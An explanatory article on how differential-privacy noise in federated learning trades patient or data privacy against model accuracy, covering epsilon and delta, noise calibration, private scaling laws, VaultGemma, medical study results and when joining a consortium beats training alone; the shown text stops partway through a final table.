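# Differential-privacy noise as a disincentive to contribute data in collaborative training

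## What does a privacy guarantee promise, and who adds the noise in joint training?

Collaborative training lets several organisations or people build one machine-learning model without handing over their data. Medicine is a typical field for it. The BloodCounts! consortium, for example, brings together five healthcare institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia to work on haematology. Data-protection rules restrict the movement of patient records between them, and a model built on one site's patients may work poorly elsewhere, because blood counts vary with genetics, environment and wealth. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, simulated such a collaboration with 54,446 blood samples from 25 centres. Joint training worked clearly better than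 training at each centre separately, and almost as well as training on the pooled records.

In joint training, each hospital keeps its records but sends out a summary of how they changed the model, and that summary can reveal information about patients. A hospital can protect its patients by adding random noise to the summary. Stronger protection needs more noise, which makes the shared model less accurate. Since the hospital joined to get an accurate model, protecting its data this way gives it less reason to contribute.

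Any data holder, whether a person, firm or hospital, faces the same problem when deciding whether to contribute its data and with how much protection. The joint model is built from everyone's contributions. A holder that doesn't join trains a model on its own data only.

### Federated learning, round by round

Federated learning is the standard way to organise joint training. A central server coordinates the work in rounds. In each round, every holder downloads the current joint model and trains it further on its own records for an agreed amount of computation. It then uploads the resulting model or, equivalently, its update, which is the change from the version it downloaded. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to holders with more records, to produce the joint model for the next round.

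Joint training works differently between organisations than between phones. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a handful of businesses that take part frequently with thousands or millions of consumers, only some of whom the server picks in each round. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people who work on projects between organisations. Every deployment they came across had a single trusted coordinator that handled contracts and onboarding as well as averaging the models.

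That coordinator might itself learn about the training data, because it sees every update, and Lyu and colleagues describe attacks that recover training examples from updates alone. The finished model can also leak training data. According to *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, researchers have extracted social security numbers from language models, and training with differential privacy stopped the attack.

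### Epsilon and delta

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of protection that dates from 2006. It applies to randomised procedures, which can give different outputs on the same data because they include a random draw. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

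Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In joint training, M is the whole training procedure, and its output is the joint model plus anything else an observer sees during training. D and D′ can swap places, so the condition holds in both directions. One patient's record can make any given observation only slightly more or less likely.

The privacy level, epsilon (ε), limits how much including one record can change the probability of any outcome. If δ is ignored, the probabilities with and without the record can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an insurer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of correctly concluding from the joint model that a certain patient has leukaemia if the patient's record stayed out. With the record in, ε = 1 caps that chance at 2.7 in 10,000, while ε = 8 lets it rise to almost 30 percent. The same bound limits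 how sure an observer can become that the record was in the data.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio of probabilities | A 1-in-10,000 outcome can rise to | An observer who starts at 50% can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 52.5% sure |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% sure |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 88% sure |
| 4 | 55 | 55 in 10,000 | 98% sure |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% sure |

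A smaller epsilon therefore gives a stronger guarantee. Epsilon sets an upper limit on privacy loss, and a real attacker may get nowhere near it. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST finalised in March 2025, report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They say the protection is less clear for ε between 1 and 20, the range many deployments use. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, put the usual choice at ε ≤ 10 for deep learning, compared with less than 1 for simple statistics such as an average.

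The definition limits only what others can learn about a person because that person's own record was included. Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If the joint model shows that a certain pattern of blood values usually goes with anaemia, a doctor can infer that a patient with that pattern probably has anaemia, even if the patient's record was never in the data.

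Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) gives the usual plain reading, that the privacy loss stays within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a worst case that shows how small δ should be. A procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. Among n records, it would expose δn on average, so δ should be far below 1/n. In *HIV-PrivFed*, where 13 European cities act as the data holders for a joint model of HIV risk, δ is 0.00001. For a dataset of 10,000 people, that would mean 0.1 expected exposures in the worst case. Most training systems use Gaussian noise, which does not fail this catastrophically. When the privacy loss exceeds ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds.

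### How much noise hides one record

Noise has to be large enough to mask the largest change that one record could make to the result, which is called the sensitivity. A count of patients has a sensitivity of 1, since adding a patient changes it by 1. A sum of unrestricted numbers has no finite sensitivity, because one record could contain a number of any size. The same problem arises with a neural network's gradient, the list of small adjustments to the model computed from a training example.

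Clipping solves this problem by setting a limit C, scaling any gradient longer than C down to length C, and leaving shorter ones alone. No record can then shift the sum of the gradients by more than C. Lowering C reduces the noise needed but discards more information from unusual records.

The Gaussian mechanism then adds a draw from a normal distribution to every number in the output. For ε below 1, the classical formula for the standard deviation of that noise is

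σ = S × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where S is the sensitivity. With δ = 0.00001 this comes to about 4.8 × S/ε. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 needs noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 times the sensitivity, and halving ε doubles the noise.

The size of the holder's dataset matters too. Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, study holders who each report a noisy average of n records, where every record lies within a range of width B. Changing one record moves such an average by at most B/n. Setting δ to 1/n² and writing α for the standard deviation of the noise, they obtain

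ε ≤ √(2 ln(1.25n²)) × B / (nα)

A holder with fewer records must add more noise to give the same guarantee. For values between 0 and 1 and a target of ε = 0.5, a holder with 1,000 records needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.011, while a holder with 100 records needs about 0.087, or about eight times as much.

Training a model requires repeating this many times. In the most common method, DP-SGD, each step draws a random batch of records, clips every record's gradient, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the model using the noisy average. Each step releases a little more information, and the privacy losses add up. Near and Darais give the simplest rule, which is to add the ε values. Ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most ε = 1, and a hundred have at most ε = 10.

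Adding up each round's epsilon overstates the total privacy loss. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a system for training across institutions, uses Rényi accounting, which gives a smaller total for the same noise. This method measures each round's loss as a distance between two probability distributions (the Rényi divergence), adds the distances, and converts the total to an epsilon only after the last round. For Gaussian noise, the distance falls with the square of the standard deviation. Keeping the total fixed over 100 rounds therefore takes about ten times the noise of a single round, compared with about a hundred times under simple addition.

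### One record or one holder

The formula doesn't define "one record", so two guarantees with the same ε can protect very different things. Under record-level privacy, D and D′ differ in a single row, such as one blood test. Under holder-level privacy, they differ in all the data one holder contributes, so an observer can hardly tell whether that holder took part.

Recent systems differ in what they protect. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) and *PAC-DP* (2026) protect records but offer no guarantee about participation. *Fed-IGTD* instead protects an institution's participation. It clips each institution's whole update, which fixes the sensitivity at the clipping limit regardless of how many rows the institution holds.

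Hospitals have a reason to prefer the record level. When each round uses a random sample of the data, any given record is probably left out, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee without adding noise. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) covers a network with five holders in each round. That is too few for sampling to hide any of them, so holder-level noise gives an epsilon too large to be usable. Record-level noise works better because each holder has hundreds to hundreds of thousands of rows to sample from. Consortium members usually know each other through their contracts, so hiding who took part has little benefit, although a firm may still want to conceal what is distinctive about its data as a whole.

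A patient with many rows falls between the two levels. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 weakens to ε = 40 for someone who contributes 20 examples. Even this weaker guarantee requires an original δ as small as 10⁻²⁴.

### Local and central noise

With central noise, a trusted party collects the unprotected contributions, combines them and adds noise once. That party sets ε and can see what each holder sent, which means raw updates in federated learning and the records themselves in ordinary pooled training. The guarantee protects against anyone who sees only the released model, but not against the trusted party or a thief who breaks into its systems.

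With local noise, each holder adds noise before sending anything. Hospitals do this in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026), and *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) lists Google, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that collect usage statistics this way. The server, the other holders and any eavesdropper see only noisy updates, and no later computation on those updates can undo the guarantee. Because each holder adds the noise on its own machines, it can, at least technically, set its own ε.

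Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted party, because every holder adds the full amount. If 25 holders each add as much noise as a trusted party would have added once, the noise in the sum is five times as large (the square root of 25). Cryptographic methods that hide individual updates from the server can avoid much of this extra noise.

The two distinctions are independent. Local noise can protect single records within an update, as in *PAC-DP*, or the whole update. Protecting the whole update is far more demanding because any two hospitals' noisy updates must then look much alike. A project can also have two correct epsilons. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) defines one for each holder's update as the server sees it and another for the released joint model. The second can be smaller because an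 outsider sees only the joint model, which combines the noise of all the holders.

### Who chooses

In many systems, a data holder is not allowed to set its own ε, even where it is technically able to, and can only choose whether to join. In the setting that Tsoy and colleagues analyse, the server designs the protocol, including each holder's noise level, and each holder decides whether to join by comparing the offer with training alone. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work on private federated training generally gave all participants the same noise setting. Some projects add no noise. One platform employee told Kuo and colleagues that the platform's collaborations did not require such techniques, and relied instead on contracts, accreditation and keeping raw data where it was.

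Where holders do set their own epsilon, each holder's best choice depends on what the others choose, because everyone's noise ends up in the same joint model. A holder's best response is the epsilon that best balances the privacy it loses against the accuracy it gains, given the others' choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every holder is at its best response, so none gains by changing its choice alone.

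## How much accuracy does a given guarantee cost the joint model?

How much accuracy the joint model loses under a given guarantee depends on epsilon, the number of records each holder has and the size of the model. A plain average shows why, because its error is easy to calculate. Suppose several hospitals want to estimate the average of some blood value in the population they all serve. Each hospital averages its own records, adds local noise and sends the result. The joint model is the average of these results.

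### The error of a noisy average

A hospital's own average misses the true value by chance, since its n patients are only a sample. If individual values have variance s², an average of n of them has variance s²/n. The noise adds its own variance, a². Sampling error and noise are independent, so each number a hospital sends has variance s²/n + a². Averaging the numbers from N hospitals divides this by N, and the expected squared error of the joint model is

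(s²/n + a²) / N

The formula that Tsoy and colleagues use for noisy averages shortens to ε ≤ k/a, where

k = B × √(2 ln(1.25n²)) / n

and B is again the width of the records' range. A holder that wants a certain epsilon therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of a = k/ε.

In one of their simulations, Tsoy and colleagues use five holders with 100 records each, s = 10 and B = 20, which gives k ≈ 0.87. Without noise, the squared error is (100/100)/5 = 0.20. At ε = 1, each holder's noise has a variance of about 0.75, and the error is (1 + 0.75)/5, or about 0.35. At ε = 0.1, the noise variance is a hundred times as large, and the error is about 15.

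| Epsilon | Standard deviation of each holder's noise | Squared error of the joint average | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 15 | 3.9 |

Halving ε quadruples the squared error due to noise. Going from no noise to ε = 1 adds 0.15 to the squared error, and going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.5 adds another 0.45.

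Adding holders reduces the sampling error and the noise in the same proportion, so the noise at ε = 1 multiplies the squared error by 1.75 whether five hospitals take part or fifty. A model trained by nine hospitals at ε = 1 is about as accurate as one trained by five that add no noise. At ε = 0.1, it takes 382 hospitals to match those five.

The proof behind the formula holds only for ε below 1, so the row for ε = 1 is at the limit of its range. Tsoy and colleagues assume that data holders still use the formula above 1 as a rough guide to their privacy loss. At very large ε, the formula gives too little noise to meet the guarantee. Neural networks are often trained with ε above 1, so their accuracy has to be measured in experiments.

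### Why more records make privacy cheaper

The variance of a hospital's sampling error falls in proportion to 1/n. The variance of its noise falls almost in proportion to 1/n², because k is almost proportional to 1/n. As the number of records grows, the noise becomes small compared with the sampling error that would be there anyway. With s = 10 and B = 20 as before, the formula gives these values:

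| Records per holder | Squared error at ε = 1, relative to no noise | Squared error at ε = 0.1, relative to no noise | Epsilon at which noise doubles the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 times | 76 times | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 times | 12 times | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 times | 2.5 times | 0.12 |

A hospital with 10,000 records can offer ε = 1 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the same guarantee nearly doubles the squared error for a clinic with 100 records.

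These figures are close to a best case. A standard deviation of 10 is the largest possible for records within a range of 20, and it occurs only when half the records sit at each end. Most medical measurements cluster in the middle, with a few extreme values. If s were 2 instead of 10, sampling error would be much smaller, but the noise would stay the same because it has to hide the most extreme record that could occur. At ε = 1 and 100 records per holder, the noise would then make the squared error about 20 times as large. Clipping the values to a narrower range reduces the noise but distorts the extremes.

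Adding records reduces the noise only when the guarantee protects single records. Holder-level privacy has to hide the replacement of all of a hospital's records, which could move its average by the full width of the range. In the example, local noise at ε = 1 would need a standard deviation of 87, for values that span only 20. A trusted party that adds the noise once needs less, but even that can be too much for a small consortium. *Practical Challenges in Differentially-Private Federated Survival Analysis of Medical Data* (Rahimian, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2022) studied models that predict how long patients survive, using data from a few health centres with a few hundred records each. The server was trusted to add the noise, but hiding a whole centre took so much noise that standard training did not converge.

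### Why larger models lose more

Training a model by gradients resembles computing an average over and over, since in each round the holders send noisy averages of their gradients. Tsoy and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. When all holders add the same noise, their upper limit on the squared distance between the trained model and the best possible one is proportional to

(s²/b + d × a²) / N

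where s² is now the variance of the gradients, b the number of records each holder uses per round and d the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. The expression has the same form as the one for a single average, except that the noise counts d times.

The factor d appears because every parameter receives its own random draw, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of d. The noise added to the gradient is about 100 times as long as a single draw in a model with 10,000 parameters, and about 32,000 times as long in a model with a billion. Clipping keeps the whole gradient within a fixed length C, so a larger model has no more signal to offset the extra noise.

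The proof covers only strongly convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point and rises steadily on all sides. These include some simple statistical models but not neural networks. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) analyses how noise acts on each layer of a neural network. The gradient of a single example changes a layer in only one direction, while noise spreads over all directions. The noise's strongest effect on a layer's output grows with the square root of the layer's width, so when noise dominates, the signal in each update shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. Making a layer four times as wide gives it sixteen times as many parameters and halves the signal in its updates. The total length of the noise quadruples, which would suggest a larger drop. A higher learning rate, meaning larger steps,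 can't compensate because it enlarges signal and noise equally.

### Scaling laws for private language models

Larger models are normally better if they have enough data and computation. Developers plan for this with scaling laws, which are fitted equations that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the amount of computation. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives such laws for training with noise. The researchers trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels. Each person in the dataset contributed one sequence of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so the guarantee covers each person's whole contribution.

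Apart from model size and number of steps, the best predictor of error was the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise after averaging over the records in a batch. A larger batch lowers this ratio by spreading the same noise over more gradients, but for a fixed amount of computation it leaves less for model size and training steps, so the best private model is smaller. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters under differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. For epsilons between 1 and 10, a good setup processes between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in ordinary training.

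Extra computation also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the error levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To reduce the error further, the developer needs more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10. Without noise, about two billion examples would be enough for a model of 20 billion parameters.

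Weakening the guarantee does not always improve accuracy. With the amount of computation fixed, raising epsilon reduced the noise less and less, until it made almost no difference. Even ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a person's data was used, yet the best training setup at that level was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. A data holder that accepts a weaker guarantee therefore gains little accuracy unless the project also increases its batch size.

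The way developers train a private model also matters a lot. McKenna and colleagues found that a setup suited to ordinary training gave very poor results at most values of epsilon once they added noise. A setup chosen for the guarantee matched the best of three standard ones with a fifth of the computation. Some published accuracy losses therefore reflect a poor setup as well as the privacy guarantee.

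### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to build VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. When it was released in September 2025, it was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document is split into several sequences, so the protection is weaker for an author or company whose text fills many of them.

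The training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The large batch made the noise tolerable. At the chosen noise level, the noise in each averaged gradient was about 4 percent as long as the clipping limit. The same noise averaged over a batch of 1,024 sequences would have been about 19 times as long as the limit, which the useful signal can never exceed. The final training error was within 1 percent of the scaling law's prediction. Developers can thus estimate a guarantee's effect on accuracy before the full training run, at least when they have small trial runs to calibrate the prediction.

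The technical report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without noise, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model that OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B (no noise) | GPT-2 1.5B (no noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
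| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing Google's *VaultGemma*, put the gap at roughly five years of progress in ordinary training. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates the effect of noise, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. But it may understate the loss for a group of data holders, because Google held all the data and could add the noise centrally. Separate organisations with the same amount of data would lose more if each added its own noise.

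The weak score on TriviaQA follows from the guarantee. VaultGemma can learn a fact that many sequences contain, but if only one sequence contains it, the model should answer questions about it almost as if it had never seen that sequence. The same limit prevents it from repeating training text. When the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, they detected no case in which it continued with the next 50. All the earlier Gemma models they tested did this at a measurable rate.

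VaultGemma was still the standard example more than a year later. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) tests four models, and VaultGemma is the only one pretrained with differential privacy. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has used differential privacy to fine-tune larger models, with several billion parameters, on thousands of machines. Fine-tuning means adapting an existing model to new data.

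### What private models learn from new data

Most data holders have a limited set of specialised records and hope to improve an existing model, so their position is closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from such data under different guarantees. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on no text from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on 355 Wikipedia articles that were new to it, 124 on artificial intelligence and 231 on other sciences, mixed with 20,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The guarantee protected sequences of 512 tokens. They then had the model write articles on the 355 topics, and a second language model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article.

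| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |

The private models scored 2.5 to 6 percentage points below the model without noise, a large loss relative to what the new data could teach. On the AI articles, fine-tuning without noise raised the share of correct claims by 4.8 points. Less than a point of this gain remained at ε = 16, and none remained at ε = 8. On the science articles, the private models kept a little over a third of the gain. Many scientific concepts were already in the model's original training data, so there was less new information for noise to obscure.

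The automatic scores are imperfect, and human raters often disagreed with them on whether the source supported a claim. But the human ratings also showed that accuracy fell with noise. Among the better articles on AI, the source supported 54 percent of the claims by the model without noise and 32 percent of those by the model at ε = 16. Developers often judge private models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word. The private models frequently had better perplexity than the model without noise, even where they got more facts wrong. A project that reports only perplexity can therefore miss the loss of factual accuracy.

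### Medical images, text and records

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 medical studies, published up to March 2025, that tested accuracy at several epsilons. In most of them, models kept nearly all their accuracy at epsilons between 5 and 10, but in many, accuracy fell a lot at epsilons near 1. The table gives some of the results. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

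| Data | Measure | No noise | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92% (ε = 0.5) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 90% | 87% (ε = 7.9) | 84% (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

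Accuracy fell more on smaller and more varied datasets, as the averaging formula predicts. Many of the good results also depend on models pretrained on other images or recordings. One group's X-ray models failed to learn useful features when trained from scratch with noise. A study of chest X-rays from several institutions is more encouraging for hospitals that want a joint model to work on patients elsewhere. Accuracy at outside hospitals barely changed for epsilons between about 1 and 10, with AUCs of 67 to 89 percent, compared with 68 to 90 percent without noise.

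Few studies in the review test joint training at more than one epsilon. Some from 2026 do, and their results differ widely. *Fed-XLM-R* sorts mental-health messages by urgency and adds noise only to adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to an existing model. Its accuracy was 92 percent without noise, 92 percent at ε = 10, 88.3 percent at ε = 1 and 80.6 percent at ε = 0.1. *FedMamba-IoMT*, which detects attacks on networked medical devices, lost between 0.95 and 1.74 percent of its accuracy at ε = 3, depending on the dataset, and was still above 95.3 percent at ε = 1. A score that weights every type of attack equally fell more steeply, because the noise harmed the detection of rare attacks more. Overall accuracy can hide similar losses in medicine, where rare cases are often the important ones.

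Other joint models lost much more accuracy. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, a simulated collaboration, adding plain Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of network. An earlier study that used a more refined method on other medical images lost only 3 to 5 points. The ultrasound study used both stronger noise and a simpler method, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

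*HIV-PrivFed* is the most informative test of a small consortium, because its data holders are 13 real cities and it reports each city's actual epsilon. The training data cover 1,427 people, with 59 in the smallest city. The joint model has only 9,857 parameters, and the guarantee protects single records. Every city uses the same noise setting, so the smallest gets the weakest guarantee. The setting that gave this city ε = 92.9 would have given ε = 20.4 to a city with 1,000 records and ε = 5.2 to one with 10,000.

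| Epsilon for the worst-protected city | AUC of the joint model |
|---|---|
| No noise or clipping | 62.8% |
| 224 | 65.0% |
| 47 | 64.7% |
| 22 | 62.9% |
| 8 | 55.3% |
| 4 | 52.4% |
| 1 | 52.3% |

The models with the weakest guarantees did slightly better than the one without any protection, but clipping alone produced the same improvement, so the noise did not cause it. The joint model lost very little accuracy down to ε = 22, but these guarantees are too weak to give much protection. At ε = 8 the results also became unstable. Five training runs that differed only in their random draws found between 12 and 73 percent of the people with HIV.

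An earlier version of the study found poor accuracy even with little noise because of its learning rate. At the original rate, the model reached an AUC of 53.4 percent both with little noise and with clipping alone. After the researchers tuned the rate, both reached about 65 percent. At ε = 8, however, noise lowered the tuned model's AUC by 9.8 points compared with clipping alone. At that noise level, the joint model no longer beat the average AUC of 56.5 percent that the cities reached by training alone.

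## When is joining still better than training alone?

In *HIV-PrivFed*, the joint model was more accurate than the model from training alone at ε = 22, but not at ε = 8. The break-even privacy level, the epsilon at which the two models are equally accurate, lies somewhere between those values. A holder that cares only about accuracy and must use the joint model unmodified should join only if the project's epsilon is above that level.

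### The break-even level for an average

The five hospitals in the running example have 100 records each. A hospital that averages only its own records has a squared error of s²/n = 1.0. The plain average of five noisy messages has an error of (1 + a²)/5, which reaches 1.0 when a² = 4. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.43, so that is the break-even level. For N holders with n records each, it is

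ε = (B/s) × √(2 ln(1.25n²)) / √(n(N − 1))

| Records per holder | Break-even epsilon, 2 holders | 5 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Large groups of holders with many records each can use very strong privacy guarantees and still do better by joining than by training alone. The table assumes widely spread records, with s = 10 in a range of 20. If s were 2, every value in the table would be five times as high, and five small hospitals would break even at an epsilon of about 2.

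But a hospital doesn't have to accept the plain average. It still has its own records, free of noise, and can combine them with the other hospitals' messages, giving each number a weight in proportion to its reliability (one divided by its variance). Writing r for n/s², the reliability of a clean average, the squared error becomes

1 / (r + (N − 1) / (1/r + a²))

In the example r = 1, which gives these errors:

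| Epsilon | Training alone | Plain average of five noisy messages | Own clean data plus four noisy messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.43 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 15 | 0.95 |

Combined this way, the messages can't make the estimate worse than training alone, because a message that is mostly noise gets almost no weight. Joining therefore no longer has a break-even level on accuracy alone. But at ε = 0.1, the hospital releases information about its patients for a 5 percent reduction in squared error, and whether that is worth it depends on how much the hospital values privacy.

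### When a protocol benefits everyone

Tsoy and colleagues put the two considerations into a utility function, a formula that scores an outcome for a holder. Holder i's utility is

u_i = −ε_i² − l_i × E_i

Here ε_i is the epsilon of the holder's messages, E_i is the squared error of its final estimate, and l_i is its accuracy weight. A holder with l_i = 1 would accept ε = 0.5, which lowers its utility by 0.25, if its squared error fell by more than 0.25. A holder that trains alone reveals nothing, so its utility is −l_i/r.

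A protocol sets a noise level for each holder. It benefits everyone if every holder's utility is at least as high as from training alone. Tsoy and colleagues prove that such a protocol exists exactly when

l_1/(l_1 + k²r²) + … + l_N/(l_N + k²r²) > 1

Each term limits the share of the total information that a holder is willing to supply. When all the messages are very noisy, holder i's privacy penalty is roughly proportional to the information in its own message, and its accuracy gain is roughly proportional to the information in everyone else's. The gain is at least as large as the penalty only if the holder supplies no more than a share l_i/(l_i + k²r²) of the total. The shares add up to 1, so the limits must add up to at least 1. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because each further bit of information from the others improves the estimate by less while the privacy penalty keeps growing.

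In the example, k²r² is about 0.75. Five identical hospitals can find a protocol that benefits all of them if their accuracy weight is above 0.19, and fifty can if it is above 0.015. Each additional holder adds a positive term to the sum, so larger groups meet the condition more easily.

The number of records per holder barely affects the condition, because n nearly cancels out of k²r². A large hospital can protect its patients with little loss of accuracy, but it also has little to gain from other holders' data.

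If all holders give accuracy the same weight, Tsoy and colleagues can also calculate the common noise level that gives everyone the highest utility. For five hospitals with a weight of 1, this level gives ε ≈ 0.44 and a squared error of 0.55. For fifty such hospitals, it gives ε ≈ 0.33 and an error of 0.14, so the larger group gets both a stronger privacy guarantee and a better estimate.

Tsoy and colleagues extend the result about group size to a broad class of utility functions. With enough data holders, one common noise level benefits them all, provided that the joint model's error shrinks to zero as the group grows. This strong assumption holds if all the hospitals serve the same population, but if their patients differ, even a perfect joint model may be wrong for some hospitals.

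The result also depends on how a holder measures privacy. In a variant of the analysis, privacy loss is how well an outsider could reconstruct a holder's records from all the messages, including what the other holders' messages reveal about people in general. Differential privacy doesn't count such general inferences as a loss. Under the variant's measure, if the holders put too little weight on accuracy, joining is no better than training alone, however many take part.

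Joining is less likely to be worthwhile when the holders train a model by gradients, because they all receive the same joint model and can't filter out the noise, including their own. In this analysis, joining is better only if the holders' noisy updates together carry more information than one holder's clean data. Since the noise counts once for each of the model's d parameters, the break-even epsilon grows with the square root of d, all else being equal. A model with 10,000 parameters would need an epsilon 100 times as high as a single average would. The calculation uses an upper limit on the error, so it is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why real models break even at much higher epsilons than those in the tables above.

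### One noise level or several

If one data holder values accuracy much less than the others, there may be no common noise level that benefits everyone. Suppose four of five hospitals have an accuracy weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 0.1. At any common noise level, each hospital supplies 20 percent of the information, but joining is better than training alone for the fifth hospital only if it supplies less than 12 percent.

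Letting hospitals add different amounts of noise solves the problem. If the four hospitals send messages at ε ≈ 0.61 and the fifth at ε ≈ 0.24, all five are better off than if they trained alone. Squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.48 for the four and to 0.43 for the fifth.

Tsoy and colleagues tested this idea in simulations with five holders, drawing the accuracy weights at random 1,000 times for each setting. They looked for the protocol that put the most information into the joint estimate while still benefiting everyone. Personalised noise always beat the best common level, except under the reconstruction measure of privacy, where it won only when the weights were small. Its advantage was largest when holders put little weight on accuracy. The simulated server knew every holder's weight, which a real server would have to find out.

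*Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) tests a similar idea on image data by sorting participants into three privacy groups. When the data were spread evenly, accuracy averaged 2.2 percent higher than when the strictest group's guarantee applied to everyone.

### Who is worse off than alone

Average accuracy can hide participants who would do better training alone. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) counted such participants among 80,000 Reddit users with 150 to 500 posts each. They trained a joint model with 10 million parameters to predict the next word, trained a separate model from scratch for each user, and compared the two on that user's latest posts.

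The comparison was repeated with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, divided among 100 simulated participants. Each participant had a different mix of categories.

| Joint model | Reddit users worse off than alone | Image participants worse off than alone |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7,377 (9.22%) | 1 of 100 |
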